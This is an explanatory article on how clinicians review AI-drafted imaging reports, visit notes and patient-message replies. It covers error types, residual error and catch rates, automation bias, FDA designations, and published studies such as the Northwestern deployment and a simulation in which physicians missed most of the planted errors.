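# How clinicians review AI-drafted reports, notes and messages, and when they should take over

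## What is an AI-drafted clinical output, and what is its reviewer supposed to do?

An AI-drafted clinical output is medical text that an AI system writes and a clinician checks before it takes effect. Common examples are reports on X-rays and scans, consultation notes, and replies to patients' messages. The text is a draft until a clinician signs or sends it, and nobody should act on it before then. Signing off means that the clinician accepts the draft, edited or not, as their own work.

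Radiologists have used AI for years. The earlier software marked a suspicious spot on a scan or moved an urgent case up the queue, and the radiologist wrote the report. The newer systems are vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text. Such a model can process an entire image and draft many of the findings, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Louis Blankemeier, who runs the radiology AI company Cognita, told Palmer that the radiologist's work then shifts from dictating a full report to "QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements" (QA is quality assurance).

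### One chest X-ray, from image to signature

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and the image goes into the hospital's archive and onto a radiologist's worklist.

The model processes the image before the radiologist opens it. Its inputs vary by product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (Harrison.ai, 2026) describes software that analyses the new image alongside earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports. A vision-language model converts these inputs into numbers, then generates text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of what came before. This procedure does not guarantee that every sentence corresponds to something in the image.

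Some products work from a fixed list of findings instead. According to its manufacturer, a2z Radiology AI, a2z-Drafter detects up to 182 findings on CT scans, and the hospital's reporting system can turn the ones it detects into draft text. If the manufacturer publishes the full list, a radiologist can know in advance what the draft will never mention. Aidoc, whose chest X-ray product First Read is expected to cover more than 100 findings, declined to give Healthcare Dive the full list because the product is not yet on the market.

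For the man with the cough, the draft might describe a patchy shadow at the base of the left lung, probably pneumonia, with a normal heart and no fluid around the lungs. The text appears in the software where the radiologist normally dictates. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* describes one such program, in which the drafted findings go directly into the report, with no separate window and no copying. This is convenient, but it also means that the radiologist endorses any drafted sentence they leave unchanged.

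The radiologist must now compare each statement with the image, search the image for anything the draft left out, and decide whether the conclusion answers the emergency doctor's question. In this case, the radiologist sees that the shadow is on the right, corrects the side, and adds a small nodule near the collarbone that the draft omitted. After sign-off, the report enters the patient's record and the emergency doctor treats the patient based on it. If the draft had been bad enough, the radiologist could have taken over, which means setting the draft aside and reporting the image independently.

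Officially, the reviewer should look at the whole image. a2z Radiology AI states that the physician "independently reviews the complete study" and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Yet the companies also sell these products as a way to save time, and Harrison.ai reports a 49% cut in reporting time in its own pilot study. Some of the saving must come from less dictating and formatting, which does not harm the patient. But if radiologists also save time by looking less at the images, they are no longer doing the review on which the manufacturer's safety case depends.

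Software can also draft from a radiologist's own words. Radiologists now report more than 100,000 exams a day through a program from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which sorts dictated findings into sections and drafts the summary at the end. The models that interpret the image drafted reports for fewer exams, an average of just over 37,000 a day up to late October 2026, according to the company. When the software only rearranges dictation, the radiologist has already read the image, so checking the text is closer to proofreading.

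### How notes and patient messages differ

Software transcribes a recording of the doctor's conversation with the patient, and a language model condenses the transcript into a structured visit note. A drafted reply is based on the patient's message and whatever parts of the medical record the system can retrieve.

| Draft | Source | Was the reviewer present? | What a full check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
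| Imaging report | The image, sometimes with earlier images, reports and history | No, but the whole image is on the screen | Reading the image again, including the areas the draft does not mention |
| Visit note | A recording of the consultation | Yes | A good memory of the conversation, or replaying it |
| Reply to a patient | The message and parts of the record | No | Opening the record, and sometimes asking the patient |

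The radiologist is in some ways the best placed of the three to check a draft, because the evidence stays on the screen. A doctor who checks a note relies on memory, which is worse at the end of a full clinic than five minutes after the visit. Replaying the recording would settle most doubts but could take as long as the visit. The recording also misses anything the doctor saw or felt during the examination but did not say aloud.

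Draft replies to patients are short and in plain language, but they can be harder to check than they look because the reviewer may need information that isn't in the text. For example, a polite and sensible answer about a painkiller may rest on a medication list that predates the patient's new blood thinner. A doctor who reads only the message and the reply won't see the problem.

### Kinds of draft error

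Five kinds of error recur across these drafts:

- An omission is a true finding or fact that the draft leaves out, such as the nodule near the collarbone or a symptom that the patient mentioned once.
- A fabrication is a statement that the image, recording or record does not support. A note may record a normal heart examination that the doctor never performed.
- A wrong-side error puts a real finding in the wrong place, as with the left-sided pneumonia above.
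- A wrong-severity error names the right problem at the wrong size or urgency, for instance a "small" collapsed lung that is in fact large.
- An outdated fact was true once. A system that takes in earlier reports can carry forward a tube that a nurse removed yesterday.

Models make some of these errors more often than others. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten report-drafting models, told Palmer that they tend to be weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, can still hallucinate (produce fabrications), and differ a good deal from one another.

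Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. If the draft mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, the radiologist knows where to look and what to look for, and may be able to check the claim at a glance. But to find a nodule that the draft left out, the radiologist must search the whole image as if no draft existed, which is the work the draft was meant to shorten. A tidy, complete-looking report also makes it easy to feel that somebody has already done that search.

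An omission can also make a sentence in the draft false. If the draft omits a nodule and states that the lungs are clear, a careful reader can check that statement, but it doesn't indicate where to look, so the reader has to search both lungs.

Omissions are also common enough to matter. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, tested a model for drafting chest X-ray reports, before and after further training on more than 150,000 of the company's exams. Sensitivity for lung nodules, the share of real nodules that the model reported, rose from 62.6% to 80.8%. These are the company's figures for an investigational model, but even after the extra training, its drafts would omit nearly one nodule in five. Specificity also fell somewhat, so the model raised more false alarms. That is a reasonable trade-off if reviewers do find false statements more easily than omissions, though it gives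 them more to correct.

### How many errors survive review

The number that matters to patients is the residual error rate, the share of signed outputs that still contain a harmful error. It depends on how often the drafts are wrong and on the catch rate, the share of harmful draft errors that the reviewer finds and corrects:

residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical example, a system writes 1,000 drafts, and 5% of them, or 50, contain a harmful error. Reviewers catch 60% of those errors, so they correct 30 drafts and sign the other 20. The hospital then installs a better model that makes harmful errors in only 3% of drafts. Reviewers now see fewer errors, begin to check less closely, and catch only 25%. Of the 30 wrong drafts in the next 1,000, they correct seven or eight and sign about 22, compared with 20 before.

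So a better model can leave more errors in patients' records if review weakens. In this example, reviewers would have to catch more than a third of the new model's errors for fewer to reach the records than with the old model. Volume also matters, because at 37,000 drafts a day, each percentage point of error left after review means 370 signed reports with errors.

The formula counts every harmful error as equally bad and leaves out correct drafts that reviewers spoil. If reviewers spoiled one correct draft in 500, they would add about two errors per 1,000 in the example. The catch rate also depends on which errors the model makes, not just on the reviewer. Harrison.ai reports that, across 14 important findings, its drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is useful help if the figure holds up outside the company's own validation, but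 the model and the radiologist both missed the other 37%.

Whether 20 errors per 1,000 is good or bad depends on how many errors the same clinicians would have left in the same cases without AI.

### Four ways to divide the work

Editing a draft is only one way to combine a clinician with an AI system. Hospitals can choose among four arrangements.

- The clinician edits a draft. This saves the most writing, but the clinician meets the system's version of the case before forming a view of their own.
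- The clinician reads first and then sees the AI result. The two readings are closer to independent, so each has a better chance of exposing a mistake in the other. The price is a full reading every time, plus the work of settling disagreements.
- The AI checks the clinician's finished work. The clinician writes the report, and the software raises an alert only where its own analysis differs. False alerts are the main cost: Palmer notes that many detection and triage tools failed in practice because radiologists had to double-check too many of them.
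- The AI completes some cases and refers the rest. The rule by which it passes a case to a clinician is called deferral. Nobody reviews the completed cases, so their catch rate is zero and every error the system makes in them reaches the patient's record. Safety then depends on how well the rule sorts the cases.

The drafting products now before the US regulator use the first arrangement, editing, as do most note and message tools. But interest in letting AI complete cases is growing, and SimonMed has said it is exploring "autonomous chest X-ray report generation".

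Research on how people work with automation has four terms for what can happen to the person in these arrangements. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output over other available evidence, as when a radiologist leaves "left" in a draft report although the image shows the right side. Aidoc (2026) itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right, and it lowered the catch rate in the example above.

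Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in a case, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A radiologist normally builds it by reading the image, and may have less of it after reading a summary. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. If a model is good at judging heart size but poor at finding small nodules, a well-calibrated radiologist accepts its judgment of heart size after a quick look and searches for nodules unaided.

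### Where report drafting stands in late 2026

Three companies have announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has granted a Breakthrough Device designation to their software for drafting imaging reports. Cognita was first, with a chest X-ray model. Hall (2026) reported that designation on 5 March in a trade article, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, belongs to Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the country. Aidoc announced its designation, for First Read, on 25 June, and Harrison.ai announced its own at the end of November.

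According to its *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, the FDA grants breakthrough designation to devices that promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The manufacturer gets more frequent contact with FDA experts and priority review. Designation is not approval, and the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness before it can be sold. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the designated devices, about 15%, though many of the others are presumably still in development.

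A designation can also cover only part of what a product does. Aidoc states that First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings, out of the hundred or more that the software is meant to describe. Other products may have designations that are not publicly known, because the FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before authorisation unless the company has already done so.

None of the three appears to have US marketing authorisation. Palmer reported in June that the FDA had not authorised any tool of this kind, and in November both Mosaic Clinical Technologies and Harrison.ai still described their drafting software as investigational. Even so, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams under a research protocol by 22 October 2026, for radiologists to review.

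Other regulators have acted sooner. In November a2z-Drafter was certified under the European Union's medical device rules for CT scans, but not for chest X-rays, and a2z Radiology AI (2026) has since announced that the imaging software company DeepHealth will offer it there. It is still not cleared in the United States. In South Korea the company Deepnoid has device approval for M4CXR, which drafts a preliminary chest X-ray report in 2.3 seconds, according to *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”*, a report from the July launch in the business daily 헤럴드경제. Korea also has its own fast-track label, "innovative medical device", and 정 (2026) reported in *식약처, 작년 혁신의료기기 45개 지정 '역대 최다'… 생성형 AI 첫 등장* that the regulator there has also stressed that the label does not permit sale.

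The slower pace in the United States may be partly because nobody has settled how to test a product that can write almost anything. Regulators have usually assessed radiology AI one finding at a time. A drafted report may contain any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last image, and Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". a2z-Drafter avoids part of the problem by using a fixed list of 182 findings, and its makers say they evaluated each one separately against criteria set in advance. Open-ended drafts will contain some kinds of errors that no regulator has tested for, and the reviewing radiologist is the main safeguard against those. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of June, the FDA had not yet laid out a framework for regulating generative AI.

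## What happens when radiologists work from an AI-drafted report?

Radiologists who start from an AI draft usually finish sooner. Blinded reviewers have found their signed reports about as accurate as unassisted ones, or somewhat better in one company's study. The evidence on speed is fairly consistent, although much of it comes from the software's developers. The evidence on accuracy is thinner, because researchers have mostly judged either the raw drafts or the signed reports and have rarely counted how many draft errors the radiologists corrected.

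### The Northwestern deployment

The most complete account of AI drafting in everyday care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. Its researchers built a model that drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body, training it on about 4.2 million of the system's past X-rays. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed the model's use from November 2023 to April 2024.

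The model took a median of three seconds to write a draft, so the text was nearly always ready when a radiologist opened the image. The radiologist could load the draft into the usual dictation software and edit it, or dictate a report without it. Only fully qualified radiologists could see the drafts, and they had to attest that they had interpreted the image independently.

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that 22 radiologists reported from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported shortly before they first used one. The average time per X-ray fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who never used the drafts did not speed up over the same period (their average went from 184 to 194 seconds), so a general change at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

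The time saved varied widely between radiologists. Huang and colleagues' table of individual results shows that seven of the 22 became slower with drafts. One radiologist, who reported 2,993 chest X-rays with drafts, went from 143.5 seconds per X-ray to 84.8. When each radiologist's change is multiplied by their number of X-rays, this radiologist accounts for about four fifths of all the time saved. The other two of the three busiest radiologists saved less than three seconds per X-ray.

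The average saving also looks smaller when every X-ray counts equally. Huang and colleagues report a total saving of just over 63 hours, which is about 19 seconds per X-ray, or about 5 seconds without the radiologist who improved most. The published figure of 29 seconds is probably higher because the statistical model gives chest and other X-rays equal weight, although 82% of the X-rays were of the chest and the larger savings were mostly on the others. The saving was still statistically significant when Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out each radiologist in turn. So the drafts probably do save time, but many of a department's radiologists will save less than 15%.

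The hospitals' logs can't show whether the fastest-improving radiologist saved time by dictating less or by looking at images less. They recorded text and times, and the clock started when a radiologist opened the image, so the measured time includes both activities. The radiologist could have saved a minute by no longer dictating long descriptions of normal anatomy, without looking any less, or by looking for a minute less.

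On a typical chest X-ray, the radiologist's changes amounted to 31 words for every 100 in the draft, and on other X-rays to 63, which suggests that radiologists did not routinely sign drafts unchanged. Some edits only adjusted the wording, but others changed the medical content. In one published example, the two versions differ on whether the fluid in a patient's lungs had improved or stayed the same, and in another the edit concerns a new nodular shadow in a candidate for a lung transplant. Each edited word was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds, while the amount of medical content that changed had no separate relationship with time. This is consistent with radiologists saving time mainly on typing, though it doesn't prove that they looked at the images for as long as before.

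### What that comparison could and could not detect

To check accuracy, other radiologists at Northwestern reviewed 800 of the signed reports without knowing which half had been written from AI drafts. Before rating each report on a four-point scale, they interpreted the image themselves, which is demanding but necessary for finding omissions. They found no difference between the two groups in accuracy or in the number of omissions or superfluous statements.

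A sample of 800 can rule out a large fall in accuracy, but not a small one. If 3% of unassisted reports contained a serious error, the rate among AI-assisted reports would have to reach roughly 7.5% for a simple comparison of two groups of 400 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Researchers would probably miss a rise to 4.5%, which would mean about 180 more reports with a serious error across the 11,980 X-rays reported from drafts. A four-point scale provides somewhat more information than a count of serious errors, but the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of the X-rays, and disagreement makes real differences harder to detect.

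Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. They found 16 before radiologists had AI drafts and 17 with them. This is weak evidence that the drafts didn't add errors, because radiologists can only correct errors that somebody notices. The counts are also too small to rule out that the drafts roughly halved or doubled the number of corrections.

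Comparing radiologists with their own earlier work accounts for how fast or careful each one naturally is, but it doesn't make the cases equal. Radiologists chose when to load a draft. If they sometimes saw a poor draft and dictated the report from scratch, the AI-assisted group would exclude those cases and contain mostly drafts worth editing. The results therefore apply to drafts that radiologists were willing to use, and how often they took over is unknown. Huang and colleagues call for experimental evidence because nobody assigned the cases at random. They have since studied 52,230 CT scans with a similar before-and-after design, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025).

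### An alarm that reads the drafts

The Northwestern team also used the drafts to look for emergencies. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a large one can kill. The software searched each new draft for a pneumothorax, then used patients' records to exclude those with a known pneumothorax or recent chest surgery. It processed 97,651 X-rays in the background without alerting anyone.

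In the radiologists' final reports, 33 X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led to a call to the patient's doctors. The software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%. Specificity, the share of all other X-rays that the software correctly left unflagged, was 99.9%, but this measure makes any test for a rare condition look better than it is. Of the 78 flags, 56 were for a real pneumothorax, and only 24 were for one that met the team's criteria for urgency. Still, 78 flags in 11 weeks is about one a day, which a department could easily handle.

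In the nine missed cases, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologist described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain. These were hard cases, where a confident statement that the finding is normal can do the most harm. The figures also use the radiologists' reports as the standard, so if the draft and the radiologist both missed a pneumothorax, the case counted as a correct negative.

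Speed is the stronger argument for the alarm. Flags were available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. A working alarm might have prevented that, even if no one had used the draft to write the report.

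### A test with planted errors

In routine care, nobody knows in advance which sentences in a draft are wrong, so Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) created their own drafts for *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. They took 20 chest CT scans with existing reports and had the language model GPT-4, working only from the text, insert the reported findings into a standard template for a normal scan. For half the scans, GPT-4 also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission.

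Three readers, one certified radiologist and two in training, reported half the scans from a draft and half from the normal template. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. With the drafts, the median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. One reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, though that reader's median fell slightly.

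Reports written from drafts contained an average of 0.27 significant errors, against 0.38 without drafts. That is about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Acosta and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference when they analyzed drafts with and without planted errors separately, but each of those groups had only about 15 reports. They rightly describe the study as a pilot.

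They did not report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected. They knew what the errors were and had the signed reports, so they could have counted the corrections to get a catch rate. The total number of errors in a signed report is a poor substitute because it includes both planted errors the reader left in and errors the reader made unaided.

The layout of the drafts may also have affected what the readers caught. The software highlighted every abnormal finding, true or false, so a fabricated finding would stand out, while an omitted one would leave the template's normal sentence in place with no highlight. The highlighting is convenient, but it draws attention to the errors that are already easier to find.

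Four members of the team, including its senior researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which Rajpurkar co-founded and which now has a drafting product certified in Europe. The study discloses this work, which is no reason to dismiss it, but a three-reader pilot with ties to a future vendor does not settle whether reviewers stay alert.

### Trusting and sceptical readers

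Other reader studies also find faster reporting, and a few record how willing readers were to accept the drafts. Eun Kyoung Hong led two of them. In one, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. Drafts from a model called AIRead saved an average of 14 seconds per image and raised sensitivity for certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. One of the five became slower. Hong and her colleagues explain, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, that this reader was sceptical of the drafts throughout, while the others tended to accept them.

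The sceptic may have been the only reader doing the full review that the system's safety depends on, or may have wasted time rechecking correct sentences. We can't tell which without knowing what each reader did with the drafts that were wrong. A manager who judged the software only by time saved would count the sceptic as a failure in either case.

Hong's other study raises the same problem. Five radiologists used drafts from a different model on 756 chest X-rays, and interpretation took about a quarter less time. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* adds that the radiologists accepted the drafts more readily as the trial went on. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they had sensibly learned from experience that the drafts were reliable or were simply checking them less, which would be automation complacency.

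*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* made the cases more comparable by having two junior radiologists read each patient's X-ray separately, one editing an AI draft and the other writing the report unaided. The edited drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and for agreement with expert opinion (4.30 against 4.14). Their quality scores also varied less, perhaps because the drafts improved the weakest reports most. All these scores are for the reports before a senior radiologist revised and finalised them. The result is encouraging for departments where trainees write the first version, but experienced radiologists have less to gain from a draft.

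Some systems fill in a structured form instead of writing free text. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) tested one that detects 63 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and enters them in a report template. Samir Rajpurkar is the chief executive of a2z Radiology AI. Seven radiologists each interpreted 50 cases, and the researchers measured agreement on each finding, the readers' confidence and how mentally demanding the work felt. Confidence and effort matter to radiologists, but neither is evidence that the report is right. A wrong draft that looks finished could raise a reader's confidence and lower their effort.

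A longer draft also gives the radiologist more to review. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* compares unedited drafts on chest X-rays from an emergency department. The radiologists' own reports had a median of 5 words, AIRead's drafts had 10, and those from a model called MedGemma had 275. Checking 275 words against an image is more work than writing five, and a radiologist may well skim them. Findings about one model's drafts may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

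### What the companies reported in 2026

The largest set of figures comes from an internal study whose results Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced in November 2026. Models from Cognita, the company's AI laboratory, drafted new reports for 237,905 exams that radiologists had already reported without AI, and the team compared the two versions on 50 significant conditions. Panels of certified radiologists then reviewed a large random selection of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned a finding, without knowing which source had reported it.

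The main result is what the company calls the enhanced detection rate, which is based on findings that appeared only in the draft and that a panel confirmed. The company does not explain the calculation, but some of the rates exceed 100%, so they must be relative to the number of findings in the original reports. The company gives a rate of 57.5% for lung nodules on chest X-rays, which would mean that the drafts contained about 58 more confirmed nodules for every 100 that radiologists had reported.

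| Exams | Number | Conditions | Average enhanced detection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2% to 109.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7% to 57.5% |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-ray | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8% to 45.8% |

A rate of 109.6% means that radiologists had reported fewer than half of the confirmed cases of that condition. Some of the unreported cases may be real oversights, since radiologists are known to miss fractures and nodules. Others may result from the definitions, which the company calls broad for CT. A radiologist who sees an old, healed fracture on a scan for abdominal pain may decide not to mention it, but a panel asked whether a fracture is present would still have to answer yes.

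The panels also found fewer errors in the drafts than in the radiologists' original reports. On chest X-rays, 91.2% of drafts had no errors, compared with 83.0% of the radiologists' reports. On bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, 3.7% of drafts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' reports. For CT, the company says only that the drafts' rates were "comparable to or lower than" the radiologists'.

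However, nobody had edited these drafts. The study compares a model working alone with a radiologist working alone, while the product is meant to combine the two. The company measured speed in actual use and found that radiologists' efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays, compared with their own earlier work. These averages include only radiologists who had read at least 50 AI-drafted exams, so they leave out anyone who gave up on the drafts early. The announcement gives no error rate for the reports those radiologists signed. The company says it tracks how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings, partly to detect over-reliance, and that early monitoring has been encouraging, but it gives no numbers.

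Aidoc's results for First Read are more relevant to hospitals. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) is the company's announcement of a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists who did not know which reports had involved First Read rated them on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system radiologists use to review each other's work.

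On CT scans, the specialists found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. On chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc presents these differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. The absolute reductions are 20 reports per 1,000 CT scans and 15 per 1,000 chest X-rays.

If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that drafts can improve radiologists' signed reports. The strength of that evidence depends on how cases came to be read with or without the software. If the more accurate radiologists adopted First Read first, or if radiologists tended to use it on simpler scans, the AI-assisted reports would look better even if the drafts didn't help. Assigning cases at random would remove this problem, which blinding the reviewers does not.

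### Additional findings and fewer errors

A high enhanced detection rate means that AI drafts often contain additional findings that could help radiologists. Their signed reports will improve only if they keep the true additions, delete the false ones and find whatever the draft left out, and the rate doesn't measure whether they do this.

A study of a different kind of AI shows how much radiologists' reports can miss. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, by Russo, describes a hospital's test of software that detects aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). The software ran on 3,856 scans, hidden from the radiologists, and flagged 101 aneurysms that were not in their reports. Specialists confirmed 55 of these and rejected 46. The radiologists had found 140 aneurysms themselves, so the 55 amount to a 39% increase in detection.

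But the software also missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found. If they had accepted its results and searched no further, they would have gained 55 true findings and lost 30, and the increase would have been 18% instead of 39%. They would also have told dozens of patients without an aneurysm that they had one. How much a hospital gains therefore depends as much on its reviewers as on the software. A radiologist who reviews the software's findings carefully and still searches the whole scan can get most of the 39% increase.

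### The catch rate is mostly missing

Patients need low error rates in signed reports, but those rates don't show how well the review works. Aidoc's 2.4% for CT could come from drafts that are wrong 4% of the time and reviewers who catch 40% of the errors, or from drafts that are wrong 12% of the time and reviewers who catch 80%. A hospital in the first situation relies mainly on the model and would be in trouble if a software update made the model worse, whereas reviewers in the second would probably notice the decline.

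Agreement between drafts and signed reports can also mislead, because the two match perfectly when a radiologist signs a wrong draft unchanged. It is safer to compare drafts with reports by radiologists who hadn't seen the drafts. Huang and colleagues did this for 14 categories of chest finding and found an average score of 0.426, where 1 would mean the draft and the radiologist always matched. Rare findings can lower such an average, but the score suggests that the reviewers at Northwestern had a lot to correct.

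Northwestern had nearly all the data needed to measure how many draft errors the radiologists corrected. The hospitals had stored the drafts, and the reviewers had interpreted the images afresh but rated only the signed reports. Even if they had rated the drafts too, the sample would have been small. If 5% of the 400 drafts had contained a harmful error, there would have been only 20 such drafts. If the radiologists had corrected 12 of them, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

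Measuring the catch rate precisely therefore requires either a very large sample of real drafts or a set of drafts with deliberate errors. Mammography researchers have already run experiments that gave readers wrong AI advice on purpose. For drafted reports, Acosta and colleagues made a start with three readers and 20 scans, but how many of the planted errors the readers caught has yet to be counted.

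## How often do clinicians miss errors in drafted notes and patient messages?

In the most direct test so far, primary care physicians missed about two thirds of the serious errors in a set of drafted replies to patients. The evidence on visit notes is less direct. Researchers know what clinicians change in AI-drafted notes and how much they say they check, but have rarely compared signed notes with a recording. One team did this for notes that physicians dictated in 2016 and found that the physicians removed about half of the significant errors that reached them.

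### A simulation with four wrong drafts

In the test of drafted replies, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were a mistake in a medication's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and diabetic ketoacidosis in a child mistaken for a stomach bug.

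The child in the simulation had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin. The condition needs emergency treatment and can be the first sign that a child has diabetes. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to confuse with a virus. The draft offered general advice about stomach viruses, which would look reasonable to anyone who read only the draft. To catch the error, physicians had to go back to the patient's message and work out what was wrong with the child, and five of the 20 did so.

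The physicians did little better on the other three errors. At least 13 missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study for clinicians. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts.

The four errors required different kinds of checks. A physician could spot the wrong drug name from the draft alone, but had to know the current vaccination advice to see that the draft's was out of date, and had to reread the patient's message to recognise the two emergencies. Only five to seven physicians caught each error. A study of 20 people is too small to show whether one kind of error is easier to catch than another, but these results give little reason to expect reviewers to correct even the mistakes they can see in the draft itself.

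Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but either left the error in or corrected it insufficiently. Only about half of the physicians who edited a wrong draft fixed the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent at least one harmful reply. Their opinion was fair for most of the drafts. But physicians can't factor errors they missed into their ratings, so user surveys will tend to overstate the safety of drafts most where physicians miss the most errors.

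The simulation has limits. The physicians all worked in one region, the patients were fictitious, and four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong. Every physician worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. In their own clinics they might be more careful because a real child is at risk, or less careful because they have a full inbox and see wrong drafts less often than in the simulation, where two in nine were wrong. Biro and colleagues suspect that vigilance fell because most of the drafts were right.

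The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor estimate of what happens in any particular clinic. For the ketoacidosis alone, five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate between 11% and 47%. Even 47% would be too low for a hospital that treats the physician's review as its main safeguard.

### What the Dartmouth team measured

In July 2026, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth presented a much larger analysis, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, which instead measured how closely AI drafts resemble the replies clinicians write. They started with 146,000 pairs of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, all from primary care in one rural health system. They set aside about 144,000 of these for training models and tested the models' drafts on only 700 messages, 100 of which were partly synthetic.

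For 300 of the test messages, the researchers compared the drafts with the replies that clinicians had actually sent. For the other 400, clinicians wrote new replies for the study. They had ample time and a separate box for each element of a good reply, such as questions about symptoms or a plan in case the patient got worse.

To score a draft, a language model took each sentence of the clinician's reply and searched the draft for matching content. If it found no match, the sentence counted as something the clinician would have to add. Whatever remained of the draft at the end counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the results as follows:

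recall = matched content ÷ everything in the clinician's reply

precision = matched content ÷ everything in the draft

edit score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model on the partly synthetic messages was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described the elements of a good reply. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say (recall), and about 80% of the drafted text was material the clinicians had not included (a precision of 20%). The average edit score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

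Human drafts also scored low, at 0.24, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Clinicians evidently differ a great deal in what they would write to the same patient. A sentence without a match may be wrong, unnecessary or not what this clinician would have said, so the score can't distinguish a dangerous draft from one in a different style.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without extra training or special prompts did so in 2% and 5% of drafts. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. The separate boxes may have encouraged some clinicians to ask more questions than usual, but reviewers in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* also found shortcomings in how the AI gathered information in 52 of 139 general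 replies.

Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt nauseated. The draft attributed the nausea to the drug and mentioned adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A missing question is hard to catch because the answer may not be in the patient's message or record, so the reviewer has to think of the question rather than find it by comparing the draft with a source.

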